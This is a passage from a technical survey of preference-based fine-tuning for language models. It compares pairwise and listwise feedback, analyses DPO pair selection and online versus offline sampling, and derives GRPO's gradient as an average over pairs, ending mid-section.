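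Fisher information is a better measure because it determines how quickly the error in estimated scores shrinks as data accumulate. If each observation carries twice the information, half as many give the same precision. For one choice among $r$ responses of nearly equal quality, the information summed over the responses is $1 - 1/r$, so a pair gives 1/2 and naming the best of four gives 3/4. A full ranking of four consists of a choice among four, then three, then two, which gives $3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 \approx 1.92$, as much as about 3.8 independent pairs.

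| Feedback | Most bits | Worth in independent pairs | Worth per response read (pair = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Full ranking of 4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Best of 8 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| Full ranking of 8 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 2.6 |

Naming one winner is never worth more than two pairs, however large the set, because $1 - 1/r$ never reaches 1. This agrees with the bound that does not depend on $k$. A full ranking is worth more the longer it is, but a ranking of eight items, which contains 28 pairs, is worth only 10.6 independent ones.

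Rankings have a smaller advantage over pairs when the budget is the number of responses the annotator reads. A full ranking of $k$ responses reduces the number of queries by a factor of about $k$, but each query requires reading $k$ responses, so total reading has the same order of growth as with pairs. Rankings are still better by a factor of 1.9 for lists of four, and the factor approaches 4 for very long lists. Naming only the best of a large set is the least efficient use of reading time in the table.

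A ranking of four responses also always contains two fully independent comparisons, such as A against B and C against D, because the judge's noise is separate for each response. It therefore gives the learner at least as much information as judging the same responses in two separate pairs, and it adds the comparisons between the pairs. The remaining advantage of separate pairs is that they can cover more prompts.

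*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared learning from full rankings with learning from only the preferred option, using 25 queries in simulated driving and lunar lander tasks. Rankings of three options did as well as the preferred option out of five. This roughly fits the count above, by which a ranking of three is worth 2.3 pairs and the best of five is worth 1.6, although the rankings might have been expected to do somewhat better.

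### Fitting the whole ranking or splitting it

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analysed two ways to fit a reward model to rankings. The first maximizes the Plackett-Luce probability of the full ranking. The second splits each ranking into pairs and fits a Bradley-Terry model as if the pairs were independent, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

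The theorems assume that judges follow Plackett-Luce and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. In a language model, the features could be the inputs to the final layer, and training would fit only that layer's weights. Given rankings for $n$ prompts, both estimators converge on the true weights, with errors that shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for the full-ranking estimator that is $K^2$ times worse than the bound for the estimator that splits each ranking into pairs, but they attribute this gap to a loose proof. With enough data, the errors of both estimators follow a normal distribution, and the splitting estimator has the larger variance.

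For responses of nearly equal quality, one can calculate the difference. A split ranking is worth

$$\frac{3K(K-1)}{2(K+1)}$$

independent pairs, or 3.6 for a list of four and 9.3 for a list of eight. The full-ranking estimator gets 3.8 and 10.6 from the same lists. Splitting therefore needs about 6% more rankings at $K=4$ and 13% more at $K=8$ to reach the same precision, and never more than a third more. It loses something because it weights every pair equally, although the pairs overlap. OpenAI's lists of four to nine responses fall in the range where the loss is at most 14%, which is small enough for other problems to outweigh it.

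Poor coverage is one of those problems. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which a policy that picks the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the learner has. A response that rarely appears in the data can get too high a score by chance, and the policy then chooses it. They address this with a pessimistic estimate, which lowers a response's score when the data contain little information about it. The loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This works with either estimator, and Zhu and colleagues see it as a theoretical reason for keeping the policy close to the reference model.

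### Longer lists chosen during training

Assuming linear rewards and Plackett-Luce judges, as Zhu and colleagues do, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) proved a guarantee that improves as lists grow, in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*. Older guarantees, including those of Zhu and colleagues, don't improve with longer lists, and some get worse. In each round of the new method, M-AUPO, the learner receives a prompt and picks the set of up to $K$ responses whose relative scores are most uncertain on average. A judge then ranks them.

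After $T$ rounds with $K$ responses each, the reward of the learner's chosen response falls short of the best by at most about

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{K\,T}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that vanishes faster. To halve the number of rounds needed for a given shortfall, one can double $K$. At first sight this contradicts the result that larger sets do not help, but that result applies when the judge names only a winner. Here the judge ranks the whole set, and Saha and Gopalan's bound for rankings also falls by a factor of $k$ when $m = k$. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ as well. It is smaller than the guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so their theorems leave open whether a better method could gain more from long lists.

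Lee and colleagues proved the guarantee for both the full Plackett-Luce loss and the pairwise loss. The leading term is identical, and the faster-vanishing term is smaller by a factor of $K^4$ for pairs, provided $K$ is small compared with $d$. In a simulation with five features and sets of five responses, the final shortfall was 0.02 for the pairwise version and 0.04 for the full-ranking version. Lee and colleagues explain that only the full-ranking version has to approximate an average over possible rankings when it chooses a set. Zhu and colleagues found that splitting rankings into pairs gives larger variance, but they compared two estimators given the same large dataset, so the two results don't contradict each other.

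Choosing the set well mattered too. With sets of five picked at random, the shortfall was 0.07 for the pairwise loss and 0.08 for the full ranking.

Lee and colleagues then used 5,000 prompts from each of two question-answering datasets, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The shortfall shrank as sets grew from two responses to seven. These comparisons hold the number of rounds equal, so a judge who ranks seven responses reads three and a half times as many as one who compares two. The experiment also leaves out fatigue, the main reason to expect trouble with long lists, because the judge was a reward model.

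In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) place an interface between an ordinary RL algorithm and the judge. When the algorithm needs a reward for a response, the interface checks whether all the reward functions that fit the judge's earlier answers roughly agree. If they do, it returns their value without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the response with a fixed baseline many times, and the interface converts the win rate into a score.

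In Wang and colleagues' method, the RL algorithm needs no more responses than it would with true rewards. The number of questions for the judge depends on how hard the reward function is to learn and does not grow with the number of responses sampled. They extend these guarantees to $K$-wise comparisons. A ranking that includes the baseline compares $K-1$ responses with it at once, which suggests where larger sets could save queries. But these comparisons are not independent, because they share the noise in the baseline's score.

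### What a ranking costs in annotator time

An annotator spends time both reading responses and comparing them. Suppose the annotator ranks four responses by inserting them one at a time into an ordered list, comparing each new response with the middle of the list first. This takes 4.7 comparisons on average, and the ranking tells the learner as much as 3.8 independent pairs. It therefore gives slightly less information per comparison than separate pairs do, but the annotator reads only four responses instead of seven or eight.

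Under these assumptions, ranking is a better use of time than comparing pairs unless one decision takes more than 4.4 times as long as reading one response. Rankings are therefore better for long answers that are easy to tell apart, but pairs may be better for short answers that need careful thought, such as two four-line poems of similar quality.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the insertion method directly in robotics, using binary search to build ranked lists of clips of robot behaviour. According to its project page, the method needs about two comparisons per clip. Each comparison yielded about 11 training pairs. The judge never saw most of these pairs, which were implied by the order. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method beat SeqRank, which builds only partly ordered lists. SeqRank's lists averaged fewer than three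 levels, compared with about nine for *Listwise Reward Estimation*.

Counting 11 pairs overstates the gain in evidence, because the implied pairs add no information beyond the judge's answers and only change how much weight each clip gets. The method more clearly reduces how much the judge has to watch, since it uses about half a new clip per comparison, while separate pairs use two.

All these figures assume that an annotator is as reliable near the bottom of a long list as in a single comparison. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists because people can hold and process only a limited amount of information at once. They cite a recommendation to rank no more than seven options, which OpenAI's longest lists exceeded. If an annotator puts the last two of four responses in random order, the ranking is worth at most 2.8 pairs instead of 3.8. Such random ordering would fit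 Tang and Feng's finding that ordering the lower ranks brought no measurable benefit.

### Judges who do not follow the model

Saha and Gopalan's algorithms split winners and rankings into pairs. Their proofs depend on a property of Plackett-Luce called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is in the set. Saha and Gopalan warn that without this property, splitting can give arbitrarily inconsistent estimates.

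Near-duplicates can make the most frequent winner of a three-way comparison differ from the winner of pairwise comparisons. Suppose judges see two almost identical short poems and one long poem. Sixty percent of the judges prefer short poems and choose between the two at random, while 40% prefer the long one. In a direct comparison, either short poem beats the long one 60% of the time. But among all three, the long poem wins 40% of the time and each short poem only 30%. A learner trained only on the three-way winners will rank the long poem above both short ones.

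Full rankings avoid this reversal, and here splitting them into pairs gives a more accurate answer than fitting them whole. A short poem ranks above the long one in 60% of the rankings, and the pairwise fit recovers that figure. The full Plackett-Luce fit gives 67%, because no set of Plackett-Luce scores can reproduce these rankings and the best-fitting scores distort the odds. The statistical advantage of the full-ranking estimator therefore holds only if the model is right. This case is plausible because responses sampled from one policy can easily be near-duplicates.

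Suppose three equally large groups of judges rank three poems A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two-thirds of comparisons. No set of scores can express this cycle, and both estimators give all three poems the same score. The full rankings contain more information than separate pairs would. They show that only three of the six possible orders occur and that each judge is consistent, so the cycle comes from disagreement between groups. Data with only one comparison per judge would not reveal this.

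For preferences that no reward can express, Wang and colleagues use a different goal, the von Neumann winner. This is a policy, possibly a random mixture, that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the poem example, it picks each poem with probability one-third.

The equivalence can also fail because the reward model is too limited to represent the true scores. Both Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assume that the learner can represent the true reward. If it can't, the full-ranking loss and the pairwise loss can converge to different reward models even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a reward model can only score length, and a judge always ranks three answers of 110, 50 and 100 words in that order. In the three pairs, the winner is 60 words longer, 10 words longer and 50 words shorter, so the pairwise loss favours length overall. Plackett-Luce instead compares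 each choice with the average length of the answers still available. The first choice is 23 words above that average and the second is 25 below, so training on the same ranking gives the model a slight preference for short answers.

A judge who never makes mistakes reveals the order of the responses but not the distances between them. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify, because in the Bradley-Terry model the learner infers the size of a gap from how often the weaker response wins. A full ranking from such a judge has the same limitation. Suppose one policy always writes a middling answer and another writes a good or a bad one with equal probability. Knowing that good beats middling and middling beats bad is not enough to determine which policy has the higher average reward.

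## Choosing the pair and sampling it from the current model

The comparisons between pairs and rankings so far have used a fixed set of responses. But the policy often generates the responses itself, and the trainer then chooses which two to pair and how often to replace old responses with new ones. These choices can change the result by far more than the few points that separate most pairwise and listwise losses.

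### Best against worst

A common rule is to sample five responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and train on the highest-scoring response against the lowest-scoring one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that sampling more responses often doesn't help, even though the best of 200 is usually better than the best of five. They trained two Llama 3 8B models and two Mistral 7B models on UltraFeedback prompts, with 5 to 200 samples per prompt. As the number of samples rose, the AlpacaEval 2 scores of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell. The other three models' scores fluctuated, declined, or improved slightly before declining.

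To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score $\mu$ and to one and two standard deviations $\sigma$ on either side of it. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairs, for 84 runs. The best results generally came from choosing a response at or near the top and rejecting one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ rather than the worst one. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than pairing the best with the worst. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$, a much narrower gap, gave only 34.6%. Still, no pairing made a model worse than it was before this training.

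Xiao and colleagues found that best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked, but not the best policy. They see this as a possible sign of overfitting. A related reason may be that the worst of 200 responses is so bad that the policy soon learns to separate it from the best, after which the pair contributes little to the DPO gradient.

For practical use, they recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five picked at random. With this rule, more samples improved the results up to a point. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but if scores are normally distributed, it is on average only $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, while the worst of 200 is about $2.7\sigma$ below. Avoiding the extreme may therefore matter more than the exact position of the rejected response. The three-point gain took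 200 samples per prompt, forty times the usual number, so a trainer with a fixed sampling budget might do better to cover more prompts.

### Chosen quality and the gap

Picking the best of many samples improves the chosen response and also widens its gap to the rejected one, so it is hard to tell which change helps. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that it is mainly the quality of the chosen response. Suppose chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Among the pairs that contain both $y$ and $y'$, the share in which $y$ is the chosen one is

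$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')}{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y') + \pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the score, so the DPO loss is lowest at

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the trained policy reproduces $\pi_w$, the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen responses limit how well DPO can perform.

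They tested this on the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, using a reward model to sort the available responses to each prompt into five grades. On UltraFeedback prompts, they first kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one from the second-highest grade to the lowest. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%. When they instead kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one, the win rate ranged from 25.8% to 36.5%. They cite an earlier comparison by Khaki and colleagues (2024), which also found that rejecting a random response worked about as well as rejecting the worst.

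In the second series, though, the gap widened as the chosen response improved. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues kept the same chosen responses and swapped only the rejected ones. Widening the gap this way raised the win rate by 0.8 points in one comparison and 1.4 in another. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap constant raised it by 7.1 and 8.7 points. Each point of reward-model score raised the win rate by 0.3 to 0.9 points when it widened the gap, and by 2.3 to 4.0 points when it improved the chosen response.

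Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, started from the same model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They propose that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it would write itself. They used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as the chosen responses and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as the rejected ones, without checking which was better in each pair. DPO on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data gave 63.0, although GPT-4o had picked its chosen responses from the output of much larger models, at a cost of about $10,000.

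In a simpler experiment on the same effect, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, and the model turned almost every word into a heading.

Pan and colleagues' formula allows for this. They give the usual range for $\beta$ as 0.03 to 0.1. A response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 2 when $\beta = 1$, but a factor of 1,024 when $\beta = 0.1$. So at the usual settings, the minimum of the loss can lie far beyond the chosen responses, in the direction that separates them from the rejected ones.

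Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap in grades grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen responses mattered until they were about as good as the policy's own, but hardly mattered beyond that.

This may explain part of the disagreement, since some of Pan and colleagues' lower-graded responses may have been worse than the policy's own answers. It can't explain all of it, because models trained on Geng and colleagues' pairs scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, their main measure, and models trained on the Tülu 3 pairs scored 32.8%, even though GPT-4o gave the chosen responses in the Tülu 3 pairs a higher average grade (4.44, against 3.98). The dispute matters less when the policy samples its own responses, because the best of several samples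 is normally at least as good as its typical answer. The trainer then mainly has to ensure a large enough gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

Training on two of the 21 pairings harmed the policy. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model, and the rejected answers came from the 32-billion model in one and the 14-billion model in the other. Even the rejected answers were much better than the policy's own, so Geng and colleagues suspect that training taught the policy to avoid good behaviour. This is less likely when the policy generates the rejected answers itself.

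### Correct against incorrect

When a verifier returns only right or wrong, every pair of a correct and an incorrect response has the same reward gap, so the pair can be chosen at random and the main choice is how many responses to sample. Drawing more samples makes a hard problem more likely to yield such a pair. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, four samples include both a correct and an incorrect response 34% of the time, and eight samples do so 57% of the time.

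Lanchantin and colleagues used groups of eight responses in their main GRPO runs but never state how many they sampled to form each DPO pair, so it is unclear whether online DPO matched GRPO on an equal sampling budget. The number matters more for their chat pairs, which contrast the best response with the worst, because sampling more responses changes both.

With random selection, the policy can also learn an unintended preference for short responses. Early in the maths runs, short responses were more often correct than long ones, so the chosen response tended to be the shorter of the two. In some unstable runs, the policy's responses became extremely short and its score on held-out problems fell. This happened more readily when Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed than when they updated it during training.

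### From offline to online training

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, a copy of the policy generates the training responses. The copy starts as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the trainer replaces it with the current policy every $s$ updates. Online training sets $s = 1$, semi-online training uses a finite $s$ greater than 1, and offline training never replaces the copy.

The maths tests were Math500, AMC23 (competition problems) and held-out problems from the NuminaMath training collection. Chat ability was tested on AlpacaEval, with a length correction, and Arena-Hard, which both use a language model to judge answers to a set of requests.

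| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106 as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
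| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On maths, refreshing the copy of the model that generates responses every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing it at every update. The semi-online and online DPO runs differ by less than two points on Math500, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.2, and all of them beat offline DPO by at least 3.5 points. Part of that lead may come from refreshing the reference model, which these runs also did and the offline run did not.

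The chat runs are a cleaner test of freshness because every DPO run kept the same fixed reference model. Online DPO scored 30 points higher than offline DPO on AlpacaEval and 12 points higher on Arena-Hard. Semi-online training that refreshed the sampling model every ten updates nearly matched online training on AlpacaEval but trailed it by seven points on Arena-Hard. Refreshing only every 100 updates made the runs unstable. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, which 32 updates cover.

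Online DPO beat GRPO by eight points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by four on Arena-Hard, and both gaps were larger than the measurement error. The reward model's bias toward long responses may have affected all the chat results, as the policies' responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues partly corrected for this bias by choosing checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward.

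In semi-online training, the copy stays the same between refreshes, so it can generate responses for many updates in parallel while training continues. This is most useful for large models, which need a lot of compute to generate responses. However, fresh sampling made the policy's choice of next token much more predictable in every maths run that used it, and adding a term to the loss to counteract this did not work reliably.

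The choice of prompts also mattered. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and maths prompts together gave 57.3%, close to the maths-only result, and did slightly better on chat than training on chat alone.

Sampling only the rejected response from the current policy achieves little. Pan and colleagues tried this with a fixed set of good chosen responses. On UltraFeedback it gave an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 37.6%, compared with 36.5% for fixed pairs and 35.8% for plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. They prove that for small $\beta$ this form of DPO is approximately supervised fine-tuning. When a policy lowers the probability of its own random samples, all with about the same weight, the updates cancel on average because the probabilities must still add up to one. Training is then left with only the updates that raise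 the probability of the chosen responses, as in supervised fine-tuning.

### Responses that no pair contains

DPO's loss depends only on the responses that appear in the pairs, so it doesn't constrain what else the policy writes. Suppose the pairs for a prompt contain just two poems, and the ideal policy writes the first 70% of the time and the second 30%. A policy that writes them 7% and 3% of the time, and gibberish the other 90%, has the same DPO loss because the ratio between the two poems' probabilities is the same.

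Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use a similar case to prove that offline DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is accurate on the training data. Their analysis rests on *coverage*, which measures how well the training responses represent what a policy might write. Assume the reference model wrote the training responses. The coverage constant $C$ is then the largest value that $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ can take. If the implicit reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the training responses, DPO's result falls short of the best policy by at most an amount of order

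$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

provided $C$ is finite for every possible policy. For a language model, this constant is enormous. If the reference model gives each token of some 50-token string a probability of 1%, a policy that always writes that string has a ratio of $10^{100}$.

RL with a reward model has a bound of the same form, but $C$ only has to cover policies close to the reference model, because RL measures the KL penalty on responses sampled from the current policy. If the policy produces text that the reference model would almost never generate, the penalty rises at once. When rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the best policy under this objective can't have a KL divergence above $2R/\beta$, because the penalty would then exceed any possible gain in reward.

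Song and colleagues tested the coverage explanation with HyPO, a hybrid method that trains on fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss but also samples fresh, unlabeled responses to measure the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 28.4% to 30.7%. Fresh responses can help even when nobody scores them. HyPO still did worse than full online RL, so coverage is probably only part of the explanation.

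Online DPO fills gaps in coverage differently, by sampling from the current policy. If the policy begins to write gibberish, some of it appears in the next samples, the reward model gives it a low score, and it becomes the rejected half of a pair. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, a theoretical paper from January 2026, proves that with large enough batches, each update leads to a policy whose samples cover the target better, which reduces the error of the next update.

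Incomplete coverage does not always hurt, because a network generalizes from the responses it was trained on. Song and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even if no pair contains it, while lowering the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses. A drop in the chosen response's probability is therefore not always a bad sign.

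Fresh sampling also can't supply responses that the policy never writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes online preference training as reshaping what a model already does more than adding to it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, gives the example of a model that got the format of its search queries wrong every time, so all its responses earned the same reward and it learned nothing. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples produced some successes that RL could then build on.

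### Fresh responses with second-hand labels

A reward model that scores fresh responses has usually learned from human comparisons that DPO could have used directly. Sampling more responses adds no human judgements, so it is not obvious why it should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with the reward model and training directly on the comparisons produce the same policy if reward models and policies can express the same preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

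The paper's experiments trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize Reddit posts. The offline runs used DPO on the original human comparisons. The runs the paper calls online sampled 25 responses per prompt from the policy and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model trained on the same comparisons. The loss, settings and number of updates were otherwise the same. The online runs won by 10 to 12 points across different amounts of preference data, and running offline DPO for twice as long did not close the gap.

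These runs would count as offline under Lanchantin and colleagues' definition, because the policy wrote its responses before each round of training. The two studies therefore tested different changes. Swamy and colleagues found that switching from other models' responses to the policy's own helped, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that renewing those responses as the policy changes also helped.

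Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage explains the whole gap between online and offline training. Their online and offline runs used the same kind of regularization towards a reference model and still performed differently. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, narrows the gap without closing it. SimPO, a pairwise method with no reference model, also does well on several benchmarks.

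Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, so RL only has to search the policies that are best under some such rule, while DPO searches all policies. As evidence, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy.

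They tested this explanation on two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, the online advantage shrank to about one point. But this result also fits the coverage explanation, because there are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so the training data can cover them more easily.

In the other, more informative test, Swamy and colleagues replaced the usual preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one human-written summary. Predicting this score with a reward model would require knowing the human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. A round of online DPO did not improve on offline DPO in this test, even though the summaries were not limited to two words. Still, all of this evidence comes from small models on one task.

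For maths with a verifier, checking each new solution the policy generates adds a correct label that was not in the earlier data, so the puzzle about second-hand labels does not arise.

### DPO in models released in 2026

Some developers still use a DPO stage, mainly for qualities that a program can't check. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an open model family from Swiss public institutions that uses DPO as part of preference alignment, after supervised fine-tuning and RL with verifiable rewards. The 8-billion-parameter model trains on online pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter model trains on both offline and online pairs. DPO is the last stage before release for the larger model, while the smaller one goes through a further stage that aligns it with the project's published charter.

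The developers of Mellum 2 went directly from supervised fine-tuning to a variant of GRPO. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program can check the answer to every prompt in their RL data, so they didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have obscured the training signal.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a post-training recipe for an open model, has a stage for open-ended requests that uses online RL with a reward model instead of DPO. The developers wanted the reward to act on the policy's own responses rather than on a fixed dataset. This is an argument against offline DPO, but online DPO, which Apertus uses, also meets that requirement. They also left instruction-following and agent tasks out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints.

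*What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work because it is good at shaping taste but does little for correctness. That criticism concerns preferences from a human or a reward model. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, a verifier supplied the preference labels, and online DPO performed as well as GRPO. The weakness therefore seems to come more from the source of the labels than from the use of pairs.

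## Group-based reinforcement learning with two responses or many

GRPO normally samples a large group of responses to each prompt. DeepSeek, which introduced the method in 2024, used groups of 64. Yet online DPO matched GRPO on maths problems while training on only two responses per prompt. This is less surprising given that, apart from one scaling step, a GRPO update is itself an average over pairs of responses. A larger group makes that average less noisy without changing what it estimates. But each extra response uses compute that could go to another prompt or another update, so the best group size depends on how much reducing the noise helps compared with those alternatives.

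### One GRPO update

GRPO is based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward the policy will earn. PPO reinforces a response to the extent that its reward exceeds this prediction. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, which saves the memory and compute that a critic needs.

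For one prompt $x$, an update has four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$.
2. A verifier or reward model gives each response a reward $r_i$.
3. The trainer turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. The trainer makes the tokens of responses with positive advantages more probable and those of responses with negative advantages less probable.

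The advantage in the third step is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so training makes the correct steps in a failed solution less likely along with the mistake. However, GRPO does get some step-level credit from responses that share their opening steps, as a later section explains.

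For the fourth step, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, write the quantity to maximize as

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big].$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the old policy's. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it when the trainer takes several small steps on the same responses. Clipping limits how far those steps can go. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops improving once a token in a good response rises above 1.2 times its old probability, or a token in a bad response falls below 0.8 times its old probability. The last term is the usual KL penalty.

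When all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened on more than 35% of prompts in training runs with 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models.

### The group gradient as an average over pairs

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, study a simpler update without the division by the standard deviation, the clipping or the KL penalty. They also compare each response with the average of the other $G-1$ responses, leaving out its own reward. This multiplies every advantage by $G/(G-1)$, which a change in the learning rate can offset. Writing $g_i$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$, the direction that makes response $i$ more probable, the gradient for one prompt is

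$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} g_i\Big(r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k\neq i} r_k\Big).$$

The bracket is the average of the differences between $r_i$ and each of the other rewards, so

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq i} g_i\,(r_i - r_k).$$

Each pair of responses appears twice in this sum, once as $g_i(r_i-r_k)$ and once as $g_k(r_k-r_i)$. Together, the two terms make $(g_i-g_k)(r_i-r_k)$. There are $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, which gives

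$$\hat g = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i<k}\tfrac12\,(g_i-g_k)(r_i-r_k).$$

The gradient is therefore an average over all pairs in the group. The term for each pair is half the product of the difference in log-probability gradients and the difference in rewards. Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic.

In the pen problem, two of the six pairs, A with C and B with D, are ties and contribute nothing. GroupDPO uses exactly the other four. When rewards come from a reward model, exact ties are rare, and pairs with a larger gap in reward get more weight.

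Every pair of responses sampled from the policy has the same expected contribution, so the expected average over pairs does not depend on the group size $G$. Groups of 2 and 64 therefore both give unbiased estimates of the same gradient. A group of 16 contains 120 pairs, but because the pairs overlap, most of the noise falls in proportion to the number of responses rather than the number of pairs.

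Even with two responses, the group update differs from DPO in how it weights pairs. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy learns to separate its two responses. The group update weights a pair by its rewards alone, and the pair stops contributing because the policy no longer generates the bad response.

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for right-or-wrong rewards with the normalization left in. They show that the GRPO gradient is proportional to the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the incorrect ones. They argue that the subtraction also removes noise, because the gradients are likely to be correlated when the same model wrote all the responses to the same prompt. For one correct and one incorrect response with equally noisy gradients, their formula implies that subtraction reduces the noise below that of either gradient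 alone only if the correlation between them is above one half, and they do not report measuring that correlation.

### How normalization treats a rare success

The division by the standard deviation makes small and large groups behave differently. If a fraction $\hat p$ of a group is correct, the two possible advantages are

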